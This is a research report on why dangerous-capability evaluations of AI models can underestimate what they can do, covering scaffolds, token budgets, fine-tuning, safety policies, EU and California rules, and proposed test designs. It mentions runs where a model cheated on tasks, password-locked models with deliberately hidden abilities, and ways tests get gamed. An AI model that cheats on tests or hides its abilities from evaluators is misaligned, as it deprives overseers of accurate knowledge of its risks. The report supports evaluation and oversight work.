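Only Naptime and Poetiq fit the whole pattern, in which one group published a score and a different group soon got a much higher one from the same model. GPT-6 Astra comes close, but one organisation ran both setups, and 62.7% was not a low score. Of these three cases, only Naptime involved a dangerous ability. The cases most often cited as warnings, Big Sleep and the espionage campaign, did not follow a published low score. They are better evidence that evaluators hadn't yet tested the right things than that their tests gave wrong results.

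Even a much longer list of tests that missed an ability wouldn't show how often tests miss one. Suppose evaluators publish 500 negative results in a year and ten turn out to be wrong. Those ten become news, but nobody writes about the 490 that were right. A reader who knows of ten failures can't tell whether they came from 500 tests, a failure rate of 2%, or from 20, a rate of 50%.

Failed attempts to improve a model go unreported for the same reason. For every scaffold that triples a score, builders may have abandoned dozens that had no effect. A rare published example is the ARC-AGI-3 game on which Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 0.0% with a scaffold. Controlled scaffold studies are a better guide because they also report the comparisons in which nothing changed.

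Some of the missing reports would add to the count of failed tests, though. The espionage campaign became public only because Anthropic detected and chose to describe it. No company would have been watching a group that ran an open model on its own computers, and a government that found a new use for a model would have good reason to keep it secret. Abilities that nobody has noticed are also missing from the list. The known cases might therefore overstate or understate how often tests fail, and there is no obvious way to tell which from the cases alone.

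These cases also come from tasks where success is unusually easy to recognise. A person or a program can check a crash, a pair of prime factors or a finished game level almost immediately, which makes it easy to keep trying until something works and then to convince others. If a better scaffold greatly improved a model's advice on planning a laboratory project, experts might need months of work to establish that. The lack of similar cases from biology is therefore weak evidence that biology tests are more accurate.

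The delays are probably also biased toward short ones. Poetiq's gain took less than three weeks and Naptime's took a few months, but people lose interest in old models, so a gain that would take three years to find will seldom be reported.

Finally, many of the people who report these cases benefit from showing a large gain. Poetiq, Symbolica and Strands Agents were all demonstrating their own technology. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 in Strands Agents' own general-purpose scaffold. Poetiq's result is much stronger evidence than the others because ARC Prize checked it on unpublished puzzles. Glazunov and Brand made their Naptime results more credible in a different way, by including a model that their scaffold barely helped. But they reported only on models with a record of using tools well, and left out Mistral's models because they couldn't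 get the scaffold to run reliably with them.

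## What laboratories, regulators and researchers test in practice

Before releasing a model, an AI company decides how much effort to put into finding out what it can do. The company's published safety policy and recent rules in Europe and California constrain that decision. These documents mostly agree that a company should assess its new models, but they differ on whether it must retest an old model after somebody finds a better way to use it.

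### What companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies covered how often to run evaluations. Seven, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, covered elicitation. This count shows only that a policy mentioned the subject, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version, so readers can follow what happened to its commitments.

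| Version | When Anthropic had to test or report again | Requirements on elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | After three months of further improvements | Spend 1% of compute on elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer below the threshold |
| 2.2 (2025) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of elicitation gains | Match realistic attackers, and consider scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts |
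| 3.4 (2026) | Every three to six months, and on releasing a significantly more capable model | Nothing specific |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) measured progress in training by effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in efficiency. A fourfold rise in effective compute means that a model performs as well as if the developer had used four times as much training compute. The policy measured gains from fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds in calendar time, because Anthropic had no good metric for them. A scaffold that appeared just after one round of tests might therefore have gone untested for six months.

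Six months is a long time when gains can be this large. Davidson and colleagues had estimated that a typical technique improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. One good scaffold could therefore have exceeded the fourfold rise that would have triggered new tests had it come from training. Poetiq needed less than three weeks to adapt its loop to Gemini 3 Pro. Still, one merit of the 2025 policy was that Anthropic could be required to retest an existing model simply because time had passed. The policy also required tests on models without safety training, and took into account that a customer might fine-tune the model, or a thief steal it, in the following months.

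Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, mentions elicitation only in its list of past changes. It requires a Risk Report on all publicly deployed models every three to six months. An old model with a new scaffold is therefore reviewed, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to rerun any tests on it. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or if it starts using one internally that poses significantly greater risks. A much better version of Claude Code running on an existing model would probably not trigger this requirement.

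One threshold in the new policy does refer to the cost of running a model. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically. Under the cost test, a setup that did the same work at 20 times the cost would not cross the threshold unless token prices fell by three-quarters. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is less specific about spending, and its example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars available. The threshold for non-novel weapons gives no budget.

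Anthropic said it dropped its early numerical rules because new research can quickly make a particular method out of date. That seems fair, since a 2023 rule about prompts would be of little use now. But precise rules also make failures visible. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations under the first policy had lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. It also reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

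Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities. Davidson and colleagues' survey gives some reason to doubt that, because by its rough estimates either of the missing techniques could have used up a sixfold buffer.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but doesn't judge whether the tests were good enough. The consequences of a bad test result have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy recommends the strongest protections for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following that recommendation alone.

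OpenAI's framework dealt more directly with changes to existing models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared the versions in force in November 2025, which were OpenAI's version 2, from April, and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September. OpenAI's framework covered new models, new agent systems and significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. A new scaffold or tool could therefore prompt a fresh assessment if OpenAI judged the change large enough. Evaluators were to use the best scaffolds then available, and to fine-tune the model if OpenAI planned to publish its weights, as it did for gpt-oss.

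### The EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed rules on non-model gains are in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most capable general-purpose models. That part calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, such as more test-time compute, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. A company must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. It must also match the scaffolds and tools that ordinary users will probably have, including those already common with similar models.

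Under the Code, a new scaffold, tool or token budget can be a reason to reassess a model. A company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include further post-training, additional tools, more inference compute and new integrations into AI systems. If the company makes such a change itself, it must finish a full new assessment before releasing the change. Better evaluation methods are another example, so a discovery by outsiders, such as Google's Naptime scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo, could also require a developer to reassess its model. For its most capable models, a company must usually update the report every six months regardless.

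These duties depend heavily on the company noticing a change and judging it important. The Code calls for lighter tests at chosen points between full assessments, but these don't have to meet its standards for elicitation. A quick test with a basic scaffold might therefore miss a large gain in capability that better elicitation would reveal, and the company would see no reason to run a full assessment.

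The Code also relaxes several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks. Suppose both score 60% with a budget of a million tokens, but with 50 million the old one reaches 65% and the new one 80%. If the company tested them only with the smaller budget, they would look equally safe. The Code rules out the exemption if the company knows of a difference that could materially raise the risk, but a company that ran only short tests wouldn't know about this one. McFadyen and colleagues found on several benchmarks that newer models gain more from long runs, so this could easily happen.

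The safety margin is similarly open-ended. It must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test, but the Code gives no number. The Code describes the attackers a company must keep away from its weights more precisely, as outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Evaluators could use a similar description to decide how much effort a test needs, but under the Code they must work out for themselves which attackers matter in each scenario.

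METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might turn the Code into its own policy. The draft proposes light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each stage of post-training and before the model is given new tools. One sample threshold is met when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. But the threshold doesn't specify a token budget. AISI found that a larger budget could lengthen time horizons on hacking tasks about sevenfold, so the same model could be above or below the threshold depending on the budget.

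According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, gaining access to a model or recalling it.

### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's summary of the law, they must also publish a report before deploying a powerful new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and pay penalties if they break the commitments in their own frameworks. The law doesn't specify how much elicitation a test needs.

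The version of the California bill that the legislature passed in 2025 also requires developers to publish a report on a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. A new scaffold or a larger compute budget therefore triggers this duty only if the developer's framework counts it as a substantial modification.

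Since a company can face penalties for breaking its own promises, it has some reason to keep them general. A company that promised to test every model with 50 million tokens per attempt would take on a legal risk that a competitor with vaguer promises avoids. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar laws, and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be.

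### Thresholds in training compute

The EU and California use training compute to decide which models their strictest rules cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators favor compute because a developer can calculate it before running any evaluations, and nobody has to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability.

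Compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. In the December 2026 reply to Pachocki, Kaplan states that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. On a plain reading of SB 53, a model below that figure is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes safety documents for its models anyway, but another company could train an equally capable model without having to report on it to the state.

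A lower compute threshold covers more of these models, but it also covers many that are far from the frontier. The people who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and suggested thresholds based on capability as well as compute. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic proposed US rules in June 2026 that would apply to models above 10^25 operations whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The revenue and spending conditions would exclude small companies, but they don't make compute a better measure of what a model can do.

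Training-compute thresholds miss improvements that come from a scaffold, a web browser or a larger token budget, because these add no training compute. Fine-tuning does add some, but usually very little, which creates a particular problem for the EU's rule on people who modify someone else's model.

Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one if the change significantly alters the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, according to the law firm Freshfields.

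That is a very large amount of computing for fine-tuning. One chip running at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the top speed of a modern data-centre chip, would need about 105 years to do it. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues allowed their attacker eight hours on one chip. Even the training on cleaned scientific text in Davidson and colleagues' survey used only about 10% of the original compute, well below a third.

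The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high. Its *General FAQ* states that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold, and that this balances innovation and regulation. This is reasonable for a hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters, which shouldn't have to assess whether the model could help somebody build a weapon. But the size of a training run doesn't distinguish the hospital from a group that removes a model's refusals and trains it to hack. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, reports cases in which fine-tuning an open model quickly and materially changed its capabilities, even with a fairly small dataset.

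Responsibility for small modifications therefore stays mostly with the original developer. If the developer continues training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the duty to assess risk continues however little compute the extra training uses. The Code also expects developers to watch for misuse after release, for example by monitoring software repositories and public forums. That helps if people share what they have done, but a developer is unlikely to find out about an open model that somebody has fine-tuned in private.

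### What published test reports leave out

Companies report their tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' 2025 practices with the Code's requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in the hacking tests and results from five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that completes a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A reader who doesn't know whether a card gives the single-attempt or the five-attempt figure could badly misjudge how near the model is to a threshold.

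McFadyen and colleagues checked system cards and other published sources, and most stated no token limit. Readers of those sources can't judge whether a higher limit would have raised the score.

Published tests of deliberately harmful fine-tuning seem to be less common than tests with tools. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most thorough example in the literature reviewed here, and OpenAI had a particular reason to do it because it was about to release the model's weights. A company that keeps its weights private can argue that outsiders will never be able to train the model that way, which is reasonable if it has strong security and doesn't sell fine-tuning. Customers who can buy fine-tuning already have a limited form of that access.

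The EU's Code would fill many of these gaps for regulators. Companies must report to the AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities, how its scores vary between setups, and what resources the testers had. They must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's work from each relevant evaluation. From these samples, an official could notice that a model kept stopping because it had run out of tokens. But the report doesn't have to be public, so other researchers may still have only the system card.

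### An outside test that relied on the developer's word

In late 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, to judge whether further development along the same lines might soon become dangerous. It considered two dangers: AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and AI that can acquire resources and keep itself running without human help. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). From this and past trends, it projected a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026 and concluded that the risk was low.

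METR tried hard to elicit the model's abilities. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used, though this partly made up for an interface that used more tokens per action. The model gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens. METR also tried two other scaffolds. With one of them, OpenAI's Codex, the model did much worse than with METR's usual scaffold. Its estimated horizon was below one hour, although METR couldn't run Codex on exactly the same tasks. An evaluator who had used only Codex, which OpenAI sells with its coding models, would therefore have reported a horizon less than half as long as METR's estimate.

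Other choices affected the result too. The horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR excluded seven tasks it considered faulty, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted as successes the runs in which the model had cheated. All these figures are within the original range, and METR didn't think any of them would change its conclusion.

But METR couldn't check everything from outside. It relied on OpenAI's statements that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, and that OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool "known to drastically improve performance". METR says it assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

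Even if OpenAI was truthful, its assurance about elicitation doesn't cover several moderate improvements that might add up to a drastic one, or techniques that OpenAI hadn't yet found. METR tested the model under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. That doesn't show that OpenAI changed any conclusion, but readers can't tell what METR would have added without that condition.

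### How much access outsiders get

An evaluator inside a company could check such assurances much better. They could ask which scaffolds the engineers use, look at internal test results, and run the model with tools that the company hasn't released. They could also see whether staff routinely get better results from the model than those in the official evaluation. An outsider with only the public interface has to guess what to try, and may never think of the method that works.

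Companies have understandable reasons to restrict this access. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove material from public reports to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, keep dangerous information from the public and protect privacy. A full account of how testers got a model's best performance on biological weapons tasks would help an attacker, and a company's best scaffold may be very valuable to competitors. These are stronger reasons against publishing the details than against showing them to a few people bound to secrecy, though every extra person with access to a model's weights or internal tools adds some security risk.

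Evaluators inside a company may become less independent, since the company can end their access or stop paying them. Anthropic's policy has rules for a version of this problem: its outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. But the policy requires outside review only in certain cases, chiefly when a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out information that readers need. It also entitles reviewers to the Risk Report with very few redactions, but not to access to the model, so they can judge whether the reasoning is sound but may not be able to find an ability that Anthropic's testers missed.

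The EU's Code goes further for most models it covers. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't use the evaluators' results to train the model without permission. They also can't normally delay publication by more than 30 working days, which gives them less control than a right to approve the text. But this access comes after release, when users may already have found what the evaluators are looking for.

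### Academic tests trail behind the frontier

Academic researchers often lack both access to a model's newest version and the money for long runs. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in published evaluations lag behind the best public models. After registering a plan, they searched a large database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They kept 18,574 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the models tested with the best public model available at the time of testing.

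The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind the frontier, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), which was released about nine months later. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of this gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the date of the tests, so they estimated it for most of the others. In the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Perhaps researchers who record the date are also more careful to choose a recent model. The estimated dates may also often be too late, which would make the tested models look more out of date than they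 were.

The index measures only the choice of model. Poor elicitation is a further problem, and papers often don't report enough for readers to judge it. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models, and 2% of abstracts, stated whether reasoning was on or off. Without that detail, readers can't tell whether a poor result on a task that depends on long reasoning reflects the model's ability or the test setup.

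Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small shortfalls could add up. If a test falls 10% short on each of nine independent choices, such as the model, tools, prompt and scaffold, it shows only 39% of what the best setup would (0.9^9). They acknowledge that the choices aren't independent, since extra compute can partly make up for a missing scaffold. Their worked example, which gives about 12%, also mixes some changes of setup with changes of model. The example is better read as an illustration than as an estimate of what the typical paper misses.

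Even so, the conclusions in just over half of the abstracts were about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A doctor or an official who reads that AI can't do some task may be reading about a cheap model from two years earlier, with its reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many of those conclusions a current model would overturn.

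## How evaluations can be designed to catch gains from other routes

Fuller reporting would help readers spot a weak test but wouldn't strengthen it. Researchers have proposed several designs that would strengthen tests, though each catches some kinds of gain and misses others.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 dangerous hacking tasks. The model solves 20% of them with a budget of 1 million tokens per attempt and 32% with 10 million. The developer's threshold for stronger safeguards is 50%, and the best-funded attacker it considers realistic could pay for 1 billion tokens per attempt. If the developer considered only the 32% result, it could release the model with ordinary safeguards, because that result is 18 points below the threshold.

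### Extending the curve

The tenfold increase in budget added 12 points. If the next two tenfold increases each add another 12, the model would reach 44% with 100 million tokens and 56% with 1 billion. It would cross the 50% threshold at about 316 million. The model therefore doesn't pass the test, so the developer has to add protections even though nobody has seen it score above 32%.

This is the main reason for reporting a capability curve. McFadyen and colleagues also want evaluators to state their other protocol choices and to compare successive models over the same wide range of budgets. A curve shows gains from inference compute but not from a new scaffold or fine-tuning. Producing one takes little more compute than its longest runs, because evaluators can work out the scores at smaller budgets from those same runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what AI security agents cost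 to run, recommends this kind of pairing.

Pairing also makes the projection more precise. With one attempt at each of the 100 tasks, the projected 56% would have a standard error of about 16 points if the two scores came from separate tests, but about 10 if they came from the same set of runs. That still gives a 95% range of roughly 37% to 75%, so the developer can't answer the question with these two scores.

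The obvious remedy is a longer run. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it looks for by checking whether more compute still widens the range of tasks a model can solve. In the invented case, 10 million tokens is clearly too few. At the prices AISI paid for its attempts with 50 million tokens, one attempt at each of the 100 tasks, with 1 billion tokens per attempt, would cost between $20,000 and $120,000 in total. A company about to release a frontier model can afford that, and should probably run the test instead of extrapolating. Extrapolation is more useful when evaluators need many repeats, several scaffolds or an even larger budget.

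Extrapolating in a straight line may well exaggerate the gains from extra tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. An agent gains exactly 400 points by making ten times as many separate attempts and keeping the best one, because the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to come from the larger group. Some systems improved faster than this at small budgets, but at the largest budgets all four were still improving by less than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens across the benchmarks as a whole.

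Suppose the invented model's gains halve at each step, from 12 points to 6 and then 3. It then reaches only 41% with 1 billion tokens, so the developer can release it. If the gains shrink by a constant proportion, the model stays below 50% only when each step adds less than about 82% of what the previous step added. A test at 100 million tokens would help to show whether the gains are halving or holding steady, but the developer would have to distinguish a score of 38% from one of 44%. That is hard with one attempt per task, because chance alone often moves a score by 5 points.

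Even a flat curve doesn't prove that the model is safe, because an attacker could split a billion tokens into 100 attempts of 10 million each instead of making one long attempt. If the model has a 1% chance of solving some task in one attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100. An attacker who can recognise a success might therefore do better than 41%, so evaluators should test both one long attempt and many shorter ones.

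A curve can also flatten because of a fault that a different scaffold would fix. In *Beyond Success Rate*, agents solved more of the hacking challenges in Cybench with larger budgets, but extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks by searching security logs. Agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key field. A scaffold that made them recheck their earlier steps might make that curve rise again.

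### Deciding what an attacker can afford

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which an evaluator can calculate from a curve without further runs. If nearly every attempt in the invented case uses its whole budget, each success takes about 5 million tokens at the smallest budget, 31 million at the next and 1.8 billion at the largest. An evaluator who stopped at the budget with the fewest tokens per success would therefore stop at 1 million tokens or fewer and report a 20% success rate. That figure would be misleading for an attacker who wants to break into one particular power station and is willing to use 360 times as many tokens per success.

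Goemans and colleagues favour asking what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. In principle this covers every route, because the evaluator can specify the attacker's tokens, skills, data and training budget. But the verdict then depends on which attackers the evaluator considers. On the straight-line projection, an attacker limited to 100 million tokens gets 44% from the invented model, so the model passes the test for that attacker. A developer keen to release the model has an incentive to decide that no attacker with a larger budget is realistic. An outside body could reduce this problem by setting the attacker's budget before anyone sees the scores.

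Evaluators also need to update the attacker's token budget regularly. If the price of tokens falls tenfold, an attacker who could afford 100 million tokens can afford a billion, and the projected score rises from 44% to 56% without any change to the model. A developer whose curve already extends to a billion tokens can update the verdict without running the evaluation again.

In an example protocol for testing autonomous AI, METR (2024) bases the budget on the cost of human labour instead. Each attempt should have a compute budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the same task. For a 20-hour task and an expert who earns $100 an hour, that comes to $4,000, which would buy more than 3 billion tokens at AISI's prices. This rule requires no guess about attackers, and the budget grows with the length of the task. But the budget could still be too low for an attacker,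 such as a government, that values the result at far more than the cost of the labour.

### Improving the setup without fitting it to the test

A curve measured with a poor scaffold may be too low at every budget. METR (2024) also published guidelines for finding out how much a moderate effort could improve a model's score through prompts, scaffolds, tools and simple fine-tuning. Like NAAIMES, METR tells evaluators to improve the agent on development tasks and measure it on separate test tasks.

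METR's guidelines divide failures by how easily they can be fixed. A "spurious" failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any task, such as when the model refuses, submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left, or waits for a confirmation that nobody will send. Evaluators should correct all of these, even those that first appear in the final test. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce these on the development tasks but leave any that remain in the test. The guidelines also describe trade-offs, where a fix for one task could hurt performance on another. For example, checking every step reduces mistakes but may use up the agent's tokens. Evaluators can either correct these failures during the test or make a reasonable attempt on the development tasks and accept any that remain.

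Suppose the developer reads the 68 failed runs at 10 million tokens and finds that in many of them the model had stopped to ask a question. A scaffold that tells it to carry on raises the score by 10 points. If the gain is the same at every budget, the verdicts become:

| Assumption | Score at 100 million tokens | Score at 1 billion | Against the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step adds 12 points | 44% | 56% | Above |
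| Gains halve at each step | 38% | 41% | Below |
| Each step adds 12, better scaffold | 54% | 66% | Above |
| Gains halve, better scaffold | 48% | 51% | Just above |

With the better scaffold, even the flattening curve ends above the threshold. This assumes that the scaffold adds 10 points at every budget, which could be too high or too low. A scaffold that only saves tokens might help less at large budgets, where the model has tokens to spare, while one that manages long conversations well might help more.

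METR's guidelines allow evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure as a success, but fixing the fault and rerunning it gives better evidence, because the model might have failed later anyway. The guidelines also include checks on the evaluators themselves. If the development score is much higher than the test score, the evaluators have probably fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks. If the score drops after they exclude or repeat runs, somebody may be gaming the test. They must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to find one.

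METR's *autonomy evals guide* estimates that an experienced small team could do this much elicitation within a month, but warns that finding and correcting failures may take a lot of labour. METR called its recommendations informed guesses, since it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall into these groups. The method is also weakest at finding gains that depend on an unusual idea. Someone reading transcripts can easily notice that a model keeps asking questions, but is unlikely to discover that a completely different scaffold would work much better.

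### Testing fine-tuned versions

METR's minimum includes fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and working independently. Evaluators who have several versions of a model should use whichever performs best. Testing fine-tuned variants is most important for open models and models at risk of theft. The cost can range from $36 of computing, in the study of a small hacking agent, to the millions of dollars that OpenAI imagined an attacker spending on gpt-oss.

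Each variant of a model needs its own curve of score against token budget. Suppose fine-tuning raises the invented model's score from 20% to 28% at 1 million tokens, but only from 32% to 36% at 10 million. The variant scores higher at both budgets, but it gains only 8 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, while the original gains 12. If those gains stay constant, the variant reaches 52% at 1 billion tokens and the original reaches 56%. An evaluator who compared them only at small budgets would choose the weaker version for the longest test. This could happen in practice if the training data consisted of short solutions.

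METR also suggests testing the whole elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, in which researchers have deliberately hidden an ability of known size. If the model scores 50% with the password and the team can get only 40% without it, their methods have missed a fifth of the model's known performance. This is one of the few ways to measure how good an elicitation team is, but a team that passes could still miss abilities that nobody hid on purpose.

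### Safety margins and forecasts

A developer who can't test every route can leave a safety margin. Many proposals leave its size open, but a curve offers a way to calculate it. If g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, B is the attacker's budget, b is the budget in the test, and e is an allowance for better scaffolds and fine-tuning, then

margin = g × log10(B/b) + e.

In the invented case, with g at 12 and e at 10, the margin is 12 × 2 + 10 = 34 points. The developer could release the model without stronger safeguards only if it scored below 16% at 10 million tokens. If the gains halve at each step and no better scaffold appears, a margin of 9 points is enough, and the model passes easily with its score of 32%. Because the margin needed varies this much with the assumptions, a fixed margin of 10 or 20 points would be right only by chance.

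The margin also has to allow for chance, which METR's protocol does with confidence intervals. If a developer has to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, it repeats the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold, or else treats the model as above it. Even if the developer ran the billion-token test and measured 41%, the interval from 100 single attempts would extend to just above 50%, so the developer would have to run more attempts.

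Forecasts can help set the allowance for scaffolds, the e in the formula. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. They projected how the leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, would rise over time, then estimated the benchmark score that went with each rating. For January 2026, they predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. For Cybench, they predicted 55% and 66%.

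The 33-point gap between the two software forecasts is a direct estimate of what better elicitation might add. The gap is smaller for Cybench, which Pimpale and colleagues think is probably because people had put far less effort into building scaffolds for it. The high forecast therefore depends on how good the public attempts at a task have been, and many dangerous tasks have had hardly any. When the researchers tested the method on older models and other benchmarks, its typical error was almost 10 points. They also left out inference scaling and warned that this might make the forecasts too low. The low forecast probably was too low, since by 2026 mini-SWE-agent could score above 74% with only a command line, though that scaffold isn't identical to theirs.

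Predicting gains for a particular model is harder still. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning methods improve. They concluded that there was too little data and that researchers needed to run experiments, especially on how well techniques combine and how much they help with dangerous tasks. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for inference compute, where researchers are beginning to find regular scaling laws. That may change if models keep improving when given far more compute than they used in training. Tillman expects developers to get better at building models that do this, and a curve fitted to older models would then predict a new model's gains poorly.

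### Testing again after release

No margin can allow for everything people will invent, so the developer also needs to decide when to test the model again. A fixed schedule is simple but can be slow to catch new gains. A new scaffold, a new tool or a large price cut is a better trigger, because these are what change the result. If somebody publishes a scaffold three weeks after the hypothetical model's release, the developer can run it on the same test tasks and see how much the score rises.

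To find such scaffolds, Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public rankings of agents, including those for GAIA, SWE-bench and Cybench, as well as GitHub, Reddit and new research papers. This takes a few people and little money. It is good at catching improvements that spread openly, which most attackers would also hear about, but it misses those kept private. A scaffold that ranks highly on a software benchmark may not help with hacking, so evaluators would still have to test the model with it. Evaluators can also pay people to submit methods. In November 2024, AISI announced a bounty for new agent scaffolds and evaluations.

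Monitoring real use can reveal abilities that no evaluator thought to test. AISI analysed 177,000 tools that people had built for AI agents to learn what the agents were being used for. A developer can look more closely at how customers use its own models, and may notice that some customers regularly get results that its evaluators couldn't. But the developer has to respect customers' privacy, and it can't monitor open models running on private computers. Both kinds of monitoring also come too late to prevent the first misuse.

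Some gains depend on data or equipment that the developer isn't allowed to have, so only the people who hold these assets can test for those gains. AISI argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring national-security information into tests. In the invented case, a government could give the model its list of undisclosed software flaws, run the 100 tasks on secure computers and tell the developer only whether the score passed 50%. That would require cleared staff and a separate copy of the model, and the developer couldn't check the result. Goemans and colleagues add that these assets differ so much that a finding about one may not apply much to another.

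Evaluators need to keep testing a system that goes on learning after release. They can save and test a copy of the weights, then test later copies for both new abilities and lost safety training. How often they should test depends on how fast the system changes. If the invented model starts at 41% and gains 2 points a month from its users, it crosses the threshold after four and a half months, before a six-monthly review. Testing becomes much harder if every customer's copy learns separately. The developer could test a random sample of copies and the ones that have changed most, but this could miss a single copy that a malicious customer is teaching a dangerous skill.

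### Cost and false alarms

Each of these measures is affordable by itself, but combining them multiplies the number of attempts. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, at three budgets, with four scaffolds, on the original model and two fine-tuned variants, comes to 36,000 attempts. Using the longest runs to measure results at all three budgets cuts that to 12,000. At $200 to $1,200 for an attempt with a billion tokens, these would still cost between $2.4 million and $14 million. METR designed its whole protocol to be run with a few million dollars in about a month.

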